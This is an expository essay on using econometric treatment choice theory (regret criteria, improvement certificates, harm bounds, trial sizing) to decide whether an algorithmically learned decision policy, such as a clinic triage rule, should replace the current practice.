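# Certifying learned AI policies with econometric treatment choice theory

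## What is compared when a learned policy is set against current practice?

Treatment choice theory is the branch of econometrics that studies how to choose between courses of action using imperfect data about their effects. Usually a planner, such as a health service or an employment office, has trial results or past records and must decide which people get which treatment. Econometricians judge a decision rule by the welfare it would produce in every situation consistent with the data, because the planner does not know which one is real. The same problem arises when an organisation considers replacing its current decision rule with one that an algorithm has fitted to data. Certifying the new rule as an improvement first requires knowing which quantity has to be larger and why that quantity is hard to learn.

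Suppose a clinic takes phone calls from people who feel ill. For each caller it chooses between two actions, a same-day visit or a routine visit some days later, and the outcome of interest is whether the caller recovers within 30 days. The clinic now chooses by a written rule based on the caller's age, temperature and a short list of warning symptoms. An algorithm has produced another rule from the clinic's past records. The two rules agree on 80% of callers. Of the remaining 20%, the algorithm's rule would move some from a routine visit to a same-day visit and others from a same-day visit to a routine one.

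A policy maps what the clinic knows about a case to an action. The written rule is the status quo policy, and the algorithm's rule is the learned policy. Each caller has two potential outcomes, one after a same-day visit and one after a routine visit, and the clinic sees only one of them. This assumes that the visit one caller gets does not change another caller's recovery. Econometricians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it would occur here if extra same-day visits lengthened the wait for routine ones. The welfare of a policy is the average outcome it produces in the population it will serve, here the share of callers who recover within 30 days. The gain is the learned policy's welfare minus the status quo's.

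The clinic chooses how to measure welfare, and that choice can change which policy ranks higher. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives the example of warfarin, which doctors prescribe to prevent strokes but which can cause major bleeding. Trials have usually made stroke the primary outcome and bleeding a secondary one. He would instead assign a value to each of the four combinations of stroke and bleeding, and average those values over patients. Similarly, a clinic that counts only recoveries might rank its two policies differently if it also counted the doctors' time.

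### Only the disagreements matter

Write X for what the clinic knows about a caller, π₁ for the learned policy, π₀ for the status quo, Y(a) for the outcome after action a, and D for the event that the two policies choose different actions. Then

gain = E[Y(π₁(X))] − E[Y(π₀(X))] = P(D) × E[Y(π₁(X)) − Y(π₀(X)) | D].

The last step holds because a caller on whom the policies agree gets the same visit under both, so the outcome is the same and the caller adds zero to the difference. The gain is therefore the share of cases where the policies disagree, multiplied by the difference in mean outcome in those cases between the learned policy's action and the status quo's. If recovery among the 20% of the clinic's callers on whom the policies disagree would be 50 percentage points higher under the learned policy, the gain is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. If it would be 20 points lower, the gain is −0.04.

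A learned policy that departs from the status quo for 20% of callers can raise or lower the overall recovery rate by at most 20 percentage points, because the rate among those callers cannot change by more than 100 points. Outcomes for the other 80% carry no direct information about the gain, however many the clinic collects. In a study that pools all callers, a 5-point improvement among the 20% is diluted to 1 point overall.

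Disagreement can cover far more than a fifth of cases. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse their own randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties. The assessment is a risk score for judges who decide on bail shortly after an arrest. In the control group, judges decided without seeing the score. They imposed cash bail when the score recommended release in 52.7% of all cases, and released defendants against its recommendation in another 5.0%, so they disagreed with the score in nearly 58% of cases. Of the defendants who got cash bail against the recommendation, 14.0% were rearrested within two years. The gain from following the score depends on what the rearrest rate of those same defendants would have been had the judges released them, which nobody observed.

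### Sampling error and identification

The clinic faces two obstacles in estimating the gain. One is sampling error, which depends on which callers happen to be in the data. If the true recovery rate after some kind of visit is 60%, the rate in a random sample of 100 callers will typically differ from it by about 5 percentage points, and the rate in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. The clinic can make this error as small as it likes by collecting enough data of the same kind.

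The other obstacle is identification, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. The econometrician Tjalling Koopmans separated the two obstacles in 1949 by asking what would remain unknown if the observer had unlimited observations, a thought experiment that Manski (2019) takes up in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Suppose the clinic's written rule has sent every caller with a mild fever and no other symptom to a routine visit. Ten years of records then establish how often such callers recover after a routine visit, but their recovery rate after a same-day visit could still be anything from 0 to 1. Econometricians call the values that remain possible even with unlimited data the identified set, and they call it partial identification when the set contains more than one value.

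Whether sampling error or identification is the main obstacle depends on the data. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that sampling error is the only concern in a well-run randomized trial. In large sets of observational records, identification is the main concern, and in small ones the planner has to deal with both. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers identification often the larger difficulty in practice. The clinic can always shrink the identified set by assuming more, for instance that mildly feverish callers respond to a same-day visit as other feverish callers do. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski (2025) calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*.

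### Choosing without knowing the true state

A state of nature is a complete description of how the world might be, consistent with what the planner assumes. Suppose only two states are consistent with the clinic's data and assumptions. The status quo yields a recovery rate of 0.70 in both, since the clinic already uses that policy and can observe its results. The learned policy raises this rate by 0.10 in the favourable state and lowers it by 0.04 in the unfavourable state. Regret is how much less welfare a choice yields than the best available choice in the same state.

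| Choice | Favourable state: welfare (regret) | Unfavourable state: welfare (regret) | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.70 (0) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Adopt the learned policy | 0.80 (0) | 0.66 (0.04) | 0.66 | 0.04 |

Neither row is better in both states, so the clinic needs a criterion. Under the expected welfare criterion it attaches a probability to each state and picks the choice with the higher average. Here it would adopt the learned policy if it gave the favourable state a probability above 2/7, about 29%. Under maximin it picks the choice whose worst-case welfare is highest, and it keeps the status quo, because 0.70 beats 0.66. Under minimax regret it picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, and it adopts the learned policy, because 0.04 beats 0.10. (That comparison is between the two pure choices; the clinic could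 also send only a fraction of its callers through the learned policy.)

The same pattern holds whenever the welfare of the status quo is known. Suppose the gain from the learned policy could be anywhere from −L to U, where L and U are positive. Maximin keeps the status quo however small L is, while minimax regret, restricted to the two pure choices, adopts the learned policy whenever U exceeds L. A clinic using maximin therefore needs proof that welfare cannot fall before it adopts, whereas one using minimax regret also counts a missed improvement as a loss.

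Maximising expected welfare requires a probability that the clinic can defend, and Manski points out that Bayesian statisticians, who favour this approach, have long struggled to say where such probabilities should come from. Maximin leads the clinic to ignore the trial, whatever its size. A planner with data picks a procedure in advance, such as "adopt if the trial shows a higher recovery rate", and averages its welfare over all the samples that might turn up in a given state. The procedure "never adopt" guarantees the clinic 0.70. Any procedure that sometimes adopts will occasionally do so because of a misleading sample in the unfavourable state, which brings its average there below 0.70, so maximin selects "never adopt". The statistician Leonard Savage recognised this problem in 1951 and called the criterion "ultrapessimistic".

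Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody picks can change the choice between the others, which Herman Chernoff objected to in 1954. This happens in the clinic example if we add a third policy with a recovery rate of 0.60 in the favourable state and 0.82 in the unfavourable one. The best attainable welfare in the unfavourable state is now 0.82, so the largest regret rises to 0.12 for keeping the status quo and 0.16 for adopting the learned policy. The third policy's largest regret is 0.20, so the clinic now keeps the status quo. Manski replies that this does no harm to welfare in itself, since minimax regret need never lead to an option that another option matches in every state and beats in at least one. That seems a fair answer for a planner whose options are fixed. It is less reassuring when a developer can produce candidate policies at will, because whoever draws up the list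 of candidates then has some influence over which one is chosen.

With two options, the regret of a procedure in a given state is the probability that the sample leads to the wrong choice, times the welfare that the wrong choice loses. Suppose a trial has a 10% chance of misleading the clinic in either state, and the wrong choice loses 0.10 in the favourable state and 0.04 in the unfavourable one. The regret is then 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 in the favourable state and 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004 in the unfavourable one. Because regret is an average over samples, Opocher (2026) stresses in *Producing Policy Recommendations* that a bound on it applies to the way of producing a recommendation, not to the particular recommendation that one sample produced. A certificate for one learned policy has to take this difference into account.

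### From Wald to Manski

The framework is older than its use in econometrics. In 1939 the mathematician Abraham Wald combined estimation and hypothesis testing in a single theory of decisions and proposed minimizing the largest risk, where risk means average loss over samples. Freeman (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, recounts that this work culminated in Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, which also connected the theory to two-person zero-sum games. Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and suggested measuring each action against the best one in the same state. He disliked the word "regret" for this because he found it too emotionally charged; the name seems to come from the mathematician John Milnor, according to Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*. Most econometricians did not take up the theory, although Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of their field, cited Wald with admiration. Work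 on the theory outside its Bayesian branch had largely stopped by the 1970s, perhaps because the computations were so hard. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, revived it for a planner who has data from a randomized experiment and must assign treatments to people who differ in observed ways. He studied rules that give each person the treatment with the best experimental results among similar people, and derived an explicit bound on their maximum regret. The bound also gives a sample size large enough to justify dividing people more finely. Opocher dates the modern literature from this paper. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter (2009) later sought optimal decision rules for estimators with a known large-sample behaviour, and Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov (2018) studied choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare from a set of candidates.

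### Why accuracy on a test set does not settle the question

Developers of learned policies often report instead how well a model predicts outcomes in data they held back from training. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) reject the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 argument that this is the criterion for a good model, partly because the future population may differ from the one in the test set. Even if the population stays the same, a more accurate model may not lead to higher welfare.

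Suppose that a same-day visit is worthwhile whenever a caller's chance of still being ill after 30 days, given a routine visit, exceeds 30%. A model that puts the chance at 90% when the truth is 50% still leads to the right visit, while one that puts it at 28% when the truth is 32% leads to the wrong one. Mean square error, a common measure of accuracy, counts the first mistake a hundred times as heavily as the second. Manski concludes that predictions should be judged by whether they fall on the same side of the threshold as the truth, and by how much welfare is lost when they do not. A very small mean square error is reassuring, but a large one does not show that decisions are bad. He is harsher about the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is based on the share of ill patients, and the share of healthy ones, whom a model flags as ill. Calculating these shares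 requires knowing who is ill, which is what a clinician has to infer from the flag.

A deeper problem is that the usual risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and Imai and colleagues object that this does not show whom an intervention would help. Their framework for bail sorts defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would be rearrested either way, those whom cash bail would keep from offending, and those who would offend only if cash bail were imposed. The clinic has the same problem. Suppose one caller has a 30% chance of recovery whichever visit she gets, and another has a 60% chance after a routine visit and a 90% chance after a same-day one. A perfectly accurate risk model would rank the first caller as more urgent, even though the same-day slot would not help her and would raise the other caller's chance of recovery by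 30 percentage points.

A test set drawn from the clinic's own records cannot fix this, because each record contains only the outcome of the visit the caller actually had. For the disputed 20%, that is the visit the written rule prescribed, wherever staff followed the rule. Even if a model predicted recovery after those visits perfectly, the clinic would still not know how the same callers would have recovered after the visits the learned policy would have chosen.

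## What does a certificate of improvement promise?

The clinic cannot tell from a model's predictive accuracy whether the learned policy would raise recovery. It needs a guarantee about the gain, and guarantees with similar names differ greatly in strength. Small maximum regret means that, whatever the true state, the procedure loses little welfare on average compared with always choosing correctly. Probable improvement means that, whatever the true state, at most a small share α of samples, conventionally 5%, lead the procedure to recommend a policy that is no better than the status quo. Certain improvement, the most demanding guarantee, means that the gain is above zero in every state of nature that the data and assumptions leave possible.

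A small maximum regret does not imply that the learned policy probably improves outcomes. Suppose a trial estimates the gain with a normally distributed error and a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the clinic adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive. If the policy actually lowers recovery by 1.5 points, the clinic will still adopt it in 22.7% of trials, so the regret is 0.227 × 1.5 = 0.34 points. This is about the maximum regret for any true effect. If the policy lowers recovery by only 0.1 point, the clinic will adopt it in 48% of trials, but the regret is small because each wrong adoption lowers recovery by so little.

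*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) criticizes mean regret for a related reason, its sensitivity to sampling error. A 10% chance of losing 10 points has the same mean regret as a certain loss of 1 point. The paper proposes averaging the square of regret instead, which gives the gamble ten times the weight of the certain loss. The best rule then gives the new treatment to only a fraction of people, and that fraction depends on how strong the evidence is.

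Small regret does not guarantee improvement either. In the earlier two-state example, minimax regret favours adopting the learned policy even though it lowers recovery in the unfavourable state.

Suppose now that the data have the same distribution in both states, so that any procedure adopts the policy equally often in each. Under probable improvement, it can adopt in at most 5% of samples in the unfavourable state, so it also adopts in at most 5% in the favourable state, however large the samples are. A clinic that wants both probable improvement and regular adoption of good policies therefore needs data and assumptions that would rule out every unfavourable state if it had unlimited observations.

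The 5% is a share of samples, which is different from the share of adopted policies that are useless. Suppose a health service tests 1,000 policies, of which 900 have a gain of exactly zero and 100 are real improvements. If it adopts 5% of the useless policies and 80% of the improvements, it adopts 125 policies in total, and 45 of them (36%) are useless.

### A bound on the loss

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, give probable improvement an exact form. An analyst examines data Y and hands a decision-maker a recommended action δ(Y) together with a number R(Y). The loss L lies between 0 and 1, and for the clinic it is the share of callers who do not recover. R(Y) is a P-certificate if

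P[L(δ(Y), θ) ≤ R(Y)] ≥ 1 − α

in every state θ that the analyst's assumptions allow. Because the recommended policy depends on the sample as well as the bound, the probability covers the analyst's selection of a policy and the error in estimating its loss. Like a bound on regret, it describes the method and not any single result.

The decision-maker also has a default with a known loss C. The clinic's recovery rate under the written rule is 0.70, so its C is 0.30. It adopts the recommendation only if R(Y) ≤ C. With this procedure, its expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C). When the certificate holds and the clinic adopts, the loss is at most R(Y), and therefore at most C. When the certificate fails, in at most a share α of samples, the loss can be as high as 1, which exceeds C by 1 − C. With α = 0.05, the bound is 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.335.

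This figure is above 0.30, so the guarantee permits a small expected deterioration. It also allows for a policy under which nobody recovers. The clinic can get a tighter bound because its learned policy departs from the written rule for only 20% of callers and so cannot raise the loss by more than 0.20. The same argument then gives 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.31. Andrews and Chen offer two other ways to tighten the bound. If a decision-maker adopts a favourable recommendation only with probability u, the excess falls to uα(1 − C). The expected loss also never exceeds α plus the average of the smaller of R(Y) and C, so if R(Y) were 0.20 in every sample, the clinic's expected loss would be at most 0.25.

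Adopting exactly when R(Y) ≤ C is the best rule under fairly specific conditions: the decision-maker looks only at R(Y), commits to accepting some recommendations, tolerates only the excess loss that this commitment entails, and believes that the loss is on average no higher than the certified figure. She has to trust the certificate, but she need not trust the analyst's skill or share the analyst's aims. An incompetent analyst can always report R(Y) = 1, which is valid and never leads to adoption. If losses are in money, the decision-maker can ask the analyst to back the certificate with insurance. The analyst would sell it to her for a premium of α before anyone sees the data, and it would pay her 1 unit if the loss exceeds R(Y). If the certificate is valid, the analyst does not lose money on average.

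### Worst-case choice over a confidence set

One way to produce a certificate starts with a confidence set, a set of states computed from the data that contains the true state in at least 95% of samples. The analyst finds each policy's largest loss over the set, recommends the policy whose largest loss is smallest, and reports that loss as R(Y). Whenever the set contains the true state, the recommended policy's actual loss cannot exceed R(Y). This is as-if optimization, in which the analyst treats the confidence set as if it listed every possible state. In effect, it applies maximin after using the data to remove implausible states, so it can lead to adoption where maximin over all states never would.

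Andrews and Chen prove that any certified decision can be matched or improved on by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over a confidence set. The set consists of all the states in which the originally recommended policy's loss is no greater than the reported R(Y). It contains the true state whenever the certificate holds, so it is a 95% confidence set. The original policy's worst-case loss over this set is at most R(Y), and the new policy does at least as well, up to an arbitrarily small margin if no policy attains the minimum exactly.

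The result can change which policy a clinic adopts. Suppose an analyst compares two learned policies, A with an estimated recovery rate of 0.78 and a margin of error of 0.10, and B with 0.76 and a margin of 0.03, where both margins hold together in 95% of samples. Recommending A for its higher estimate gives a certified loss of 1 − (0.78 − 0.10) = 0.32, so the clinic keeps its written rule. Minimizing the worst-case loss selects B, with a certified loss of 0.27, and the clinic adopts it. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov et al., 2025) builds on this kind of choice. But the theorem does not determine which confidence set to use, and two certificates often cannot be ranked because each is tighter in some samples.

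All this assumes that the loss has an upper limit. Without one, the 5% of samples in which a P-certificate fails could make the expected loss arbitrarily large. Andrews and Chen therefore also study E-certificates, which require the average of L/R(Y) to be at most 1 in every state. They derive these certificates from e-values. An e-value is the payoff of a $1 bet that returns at most $1 on average if a given state is true, so a large payoff is evidence against that state. The analyst divides the loss in each state by its e-value and picks the action whose largest adjusted loss is smallest. A decision-maker who adopts only when R(Y) ≤ C then has an expected loss of at most 2C. If the default costs a clinic $300 per caller, the guarantee is $600. This is much weaker than the earlier guarantee of 0.335 against a default loss of 0.30, but a P-certificate can't guarantee any limit on the expected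 loss when the loss itself is unlimited.

### Hypothesis tests as adoption rules

Adopting when R(Y) ≤ C amounts to a hypothesis test. The clinic switches only if the data reject, at level α, the hypothesis that the recommended policy loses at least as much as the status quo. Manski thinks such tests are a poor way to choose treatments. By convention, the probability of wrongly adopting an innovation is set at 5% and that of wrongly rejecting one at 10 to 20%, but testing theory doesn't justify either number or the gap between them. Testing also ignores the size of the welfare loss from an error, and in its standard form it handles only two treatments. Manski adds that a decision-maker who faces several hypotheses consistent with the evidence can choose an action without accepting one and rejecting the others.

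Manski's leading example is an early COVID-19 trial in China that added the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir to standard care. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs died, against 25 of the 100 on standard care alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality ran from −17.3 to +5.7 percentage points. Because it included zero, the trial's report concluded that there was no benefit, and US treatment guidelines later described the findings as negative. But zero has no special status within a confidence interval, and the data were as compatible with a fall of 11 points as with no change. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce mortality, so the early estimate was misleading. Manski's complaint is about what clinicians could reasonably infer at the time, when they had no well-established treatment to defer to.

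The choice of guarantee also affects how much data a trial needs. A melanoma trial that compared lymph node surgery with observation enrolled 1,939 patients, a number set by a conventional power calculation. Its designers regarded a 5-percentage-point difference in survival as important and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which implies they could tolerate a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have kept maximum regret below that level, assuming that a common side effect of the surgery reduces a patient's welfare by a fifth.

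A conventional test gives far more weight to harmful adoptions than to missed improvements. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, assigned separate weights to the regret from adopting an inferior innovation and the regret from rejecting a superior one. If the weights are equal, the clinic should adopt whenever the estimated gain is positive, which corresponds to a test at the 50% level. A 5% test is the minimax-regret choice only if regret from harmful adoptions counts about 102 times as much as regret from missed improvements. For a 1% test, the factor is 970. A milder aversion to losses, with a factor of 3, leads to a test at the 34% level, as Tetenov (2014) points out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*.

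In the trial with a standard error of 2 points, a one-sided 5% test adopts the policy only if the estimated gain exceeds 3.3 points. Its regret from missed improvements is largest when the true gain is about 2.9 points. The test then rejects the policy 58% of the time, for a regret of 1.67 points. Its regret from harmful adoptions is largest when the policy lowers recovery by about 0.84 points. The test then adopts the policy in 1.95% of trials, for a regret of 0.0163 points, which is about 102 times smaller than the largest regret from missed improvements.

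The factor is much lower if the loss ignores the size of errors. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, show that testing has a basis in Wald's theory when the loss depends only on which kind of error occurs. Using a test with a 5% chance of wrongly adopting and a 20% chance of missing a specified effect then means treating the first error as four times as bad as the second. But this calculation assigns no loss to missing an improvement smaller than the specified effect. For a clinic with many thousands of callers, a 1-point improvement is worth having, so the factor of 102 seems to better describe what a 5% test would do there.

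### Why protect the default?

Some protection for the status quo is still reasonable. The clinic has observed its own recovery rate for years, but it knows the learned policy's rate only through an analysis it may be unable to check. Andrews and Chen have in mind such a decision-maker, who will take a limited risk for a plausible gain. Manski allows that the burden of proof might fall on an innovation when standard care is known to produce good outcomes, but neither his argument nor theirs gives a reason to choose 5% in particular.

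Tetenov gives a different justification, which yields a numerical threshold. Suppose that the proponent of an innovation knows whether it works, pays c for a trial, and earns b if the regulator approves it. If useless innovations pass with a probability below c/b, their proponents lose money on average by testing them, so they have no reason to run a trial. This deterrence makes a strict test a good strategy for a regulator who expects an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals. Repeating the trial until it succeeds also loses money on average, since every attempt costs c.

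The required significance level depends on the costs and benefits in each case. For a representative drug, Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, compares a final-stage trial cost of $119.2 million with an estimated benefit of $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. For a drug with 5.5 times the average sales, the level falls to 2.7%. By the same logic, a developer who can evaluate a triage policy for $10,000 and hopes to win a $1 million contract should be held to a level below 1%. The argument does not apply to a clinic that built the policy itself and has nothing to gain from adopting a bad one.

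### Does a better average protect individuals?

Everything so far concerns averages, and a policy with a positive gain can still harm many people. Suppose that 70% of callers would recover if all of them had routine visits and 73% if all had same-day visits. Same-day visits might harm some callers, for example through infections in a crowded waiting room. Let h be the share who would recover only after a routine visit and b the share who would recover only after a same-day visit. Then b − h = 0.03. The callers in h are among the 27% who do not recover after a same-day visit, so h cannot exceed 0.27. It can be as low as 0. Both extremes fit the recovery rates:

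| Caller recovers | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| After either visit | 70% | 43% |
| Only after a routine visit | 0% | 27% |
| Only after a same-day visit | 3% | 30% |
| After neither visit | 27% | 0% |

A randomized trial of any size would produce the same data in both columns, because no caller has both visits. In general, the fraction harmed is at most the smaller of the old recovery rate and the new non-recovery rate. *What's the Harm?* (2022) established the sharp version of these bounds, using what is known about each person. Suppose recovery rises from 95% to 99% in the younger half of callers and from 45% to 47% in the older half. The averages are again 70% and 73%, but at most 1% of the younger callers and 45% of the older ones could be harmed, or 23% overall.

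Harm is more limited when the new policy changes few decisions. If the 3-point gain comes from the 20% of callers on whom the two policies disagree, recovery in that group rises by 15 points. Harmed callers recover under the old policy but not under the new one, so their share of the group can't exceed either the share who recover under the old policy or the share who fail to recover under the new one. These two shares add up to 85%, so the smaller is at most 42.5% of the group, or 8.5% of all callers.

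A clinic might want to count harm more heavily than missed benefit. If harm counts double, the value of switching all callers to same-day visits is b − 2h = 0.03 − h, which could be anything from +0.03 to −0.24. With equal weights, the value is b − h = 0.03, whatever h is. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) studies losses like these, which depend on what would have happened under every action. Koch and Imai prove that data can rank all policies under such a loss only if the loss is additive, meaning that apart from a term that is the same for every action, it is a sum of parts that each involve one potential outcome. They assume that recorded characteristics account for any link between the action taken and the potential outcomes, and that every action had some chance of being taken in every kind of case.

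An additive loss can rank policies in a way that no ordinary loss based on realised outcomes can, but only when there are three or more actions. For example, a judge who can release, supervise or detain a defendant might add a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. Data can inform this penalty because it depends on only one potential outcome at a time.

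*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the fraction of people harmed directly. Its rule for switching a new person from the default to the new action keeps the probability that she is both switched and harmed at or below α. Among 1,000 new people, the expected number harmed is then at most 1,000α.

For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that switching from the default to the new action would harm her. Past records don't show harm directly, but anyone the new action would harm must have done badly if she got it and well if she got the default. The method flags all such records, scores how promising the switch looks for each person, and counts the flagged records that score at least as high as the new person. If 30 do in a comparison set of 999, the p-value is (1 + 30)/(1 + 999) = 0.031. This is below α = 0.05, so the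 method switches her. To avoid needless caution, it compares her with treated or untreated records, whichever give the tighter bound for people like her.

The guarantee requires that the outcome has two possible values, that there is no interference or hidden confounding, and that new people come from the same population as the data. In a randomized experiment, it holds at any sample size, even if the model behind the scores is wrong. With observational records, it holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires a good model of either who received which action or the outcomes. Because α is an average over everyone, the harm could be concentrated in one group.

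Such protection can greatly reduce the gain. If the clinic could not tell its callers apart, each switch to a same-day visit would carry a worst-case harm probability of 0.27. Under a 5% limit, the clinic could switch only 0.05/0.27 = 18.5% of callers, chosen at random, and the gain would shrink from 3 points to 0.56. Jin and Egami show that the best rule under the limit prioritizes people with the largest expected gain per unit of worst-case harm. They apply their method to an experiment with an AI-based intervention to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

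### Objections to counting harm

Comparing treatments by how many people each would harm can produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a tuberculosis example with six outcomes, from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent disease (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
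| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant disease (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A clinic that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, checking each time only that at least as many patients gained as lost, could therefore end up with a policy that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment. Comparing average welfare avoids this problem because successive gains add up. In this example, the average outcome is 3.5 under all three treatments. Sawant and Stensrud therefore prefer to define harm as a fall in expected utility.

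Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object with a game of Russian roulette in which a player must choose between a gun with one bullet in six chambers and a gun with one bullet in seven. Suppose a life saved by choosing the seven-chamber gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, and the two outcomes are independent. The seven-chamber gun then scores 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 and the six-chamber gun 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, so the player should pick the more dangerous gun. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that unequal weights can be reasonable in other settings with the same probabilities. If cash bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%, a judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state itself inflicts. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard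 axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, if they are defined over all potential outcomes, though the preferences can be circular when one looks only at realised outcomes.

It is also unclear whether "she would have recovered" has a definite answer. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) addresses the statistician Philip Dawid's concern that counterfactuals about individuals presuppose a deterministic world by adapting their meaning to allow for chance. Suppose that a same-day visit raises every caller's chance of recovery from 70% to 73%, and that luck decides each outcome independently. Then 0.70 × 0.27 = 18.9% of callers count as harmed, even though the switch improved everyone's chances. It would be odd to reject the policy on their behalf. If the same 18.9% are instead callers with an unrecorded allergy, the objection to the policy is serious. Koch and colleagues' proof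 of coherence does not help the clinic find out which case it faces.

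## What can a randomized trial certify, and what does choosing among many policies cost?

A randomized trial is the most dependable way to certify that a policy raises average welfare, although it cannot identify which individuals the policy harms. The trial assigns callers to policies at random, so apart from the policy, the groups differ only by chance. The main remaining obstacle is sampling error, provided the groups do not affect each other, for instance by competing for the same appointments.

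Suppose the clinic chooses one learned policy before the trial begins. It assigns 2,000 callers to that policy and 2,000 to the written rule, and 73% recover in the first group against 70% in the second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.73 × 0.27/2,000 + 0.70 × 0.30/2,000) = 0.0143, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the gain is 0.03 − 1.645 × 0.0143 = 0.0065. The clinic can certify an improvement, though the gain may be less than one percentage point. If the true gain is 3 percentage points, a trial of this size will certify an improvement 68% of the time.

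The clinic can get a better bound from the same 4,000 calls if its software records what both policies would have chosen for every caller. It can then analyze only the 20% of callers on whom the policies disagree, about 400 in each group. If 75% of them recover under the learned policy and 60% under the written rule, the difference is 15 points with a standard error of 3.3. Multiplying both by 0.20 gives an overall gain of 3 points with a standard error of 0.65, and the lower bound rises to 1.9 points.

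### The best of 20 candidates

Now suppose a developer submits 20 policies, the clinic runs a separate 4,000-caller trial of each, and the 3-point gain is the best of the 20 results. This is much weaker evidence, because picking the best result favors policies that got lucky, so the winner's estimate tends to be too high. If all 20 policies were useless, the highest estimated gain would still average 2.7 points, and at least one policy would pass the 5% test 64% of the time.

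To allow for this, the clinic needs a margin that covers all 20 errors at once. A single standardized error stays below 2.80 in 99.74% of samples, so 20 independent ones all stay below it in about 95%. Replacing 1.645 with 2.80 gives a lower bound of 0.03 − 2.80 × 0.0143 = −0.010, so the clinic can no longer certify the winner. A policy with a true gain of 3 points would now pass only 24% of the time.

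Using one control group for all 20 candidates would require 38,000 fewer callers. It would also correlate the estimates, because a control group that does poorly by chance makes every candidate look better. The multiplier falls to about 2.65 and the bound rises to −0.008, which is still too low to certify the winner. The clinic would do better to run a fresh trial of the winner alone, where the multiplier is again 1.645. Or it could compare only the callers for whom the winner and the written rule disagree. If those are 20% of callers and the results are as above, the bound is 0.03 − 2.80 × 0.0065 = +0.012, even after allowing for 20 candidates.

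### How large a trial does minimax regret require?

A clinic that wants small regret can act on much weaker evidence. Karl Schlag (2006) and Jörg Stoye (2009) proved that with two groups of equal size, a clinic minimizes its maximum regret by adopting the policy with more recoveries and tossing a coin if there is a tie. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, report the exact maximum regret for several sample sizes.

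| Callers per group | Maximum regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.43 |
| 60 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.20 |
| 200 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 0.69 |

With 60 or more callers, these values of maximum regret are very close to 12 points divided by the square root of the group size. By that formula, maximum regret is 1 point with about 145 callers per group and 0.27 points with 2,000. The clinic would need about 2,800 callers per group for an 80% chance of certifying a true gain of 3 points.

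The same rule remains optimal for any number of policies with equal-sized groups, so a clinic that follows minimax regret adopts whichever of the 20 candidates or the written rule did best in the trial, with no correction for selection. Selection makes the winner's estimate too high, but with equal-sized groups it gives no reason to prefer one of the losers. The correction matters when the clinic makes promises about how well the winner will perform.

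Many organisations have long records of their current policy but only a small trial of the new one. The extra records help little, according to calculations by Guggenberger and Huang, although no general formula exists for the best rule when the groups are unequal. Maximum regret is 1.55 points with 60 callers in each group, but about 2.8 points when the same 120 callers are split into groups of 10 and 110.

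These calculations are hard because there are so many possible rules, about 10^13,637 with 300 callers per group, even after using symmetry to narrow the search. Guggenberger and Huang treat the problem as a game between the planner, who picks a rule, and an imaginary opponent, who picks the recovery rates that make regret largest. In each round, each side plays its best reply to the average of the other's past moves. The planner's best reply is easy to find. Bayes' rule gives each policy's expected recovery rate after every possible trial result, and the planner picks the policy with the higher rate. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the resulting rule's maximum regret was within 0.0001 points of the known minimum.

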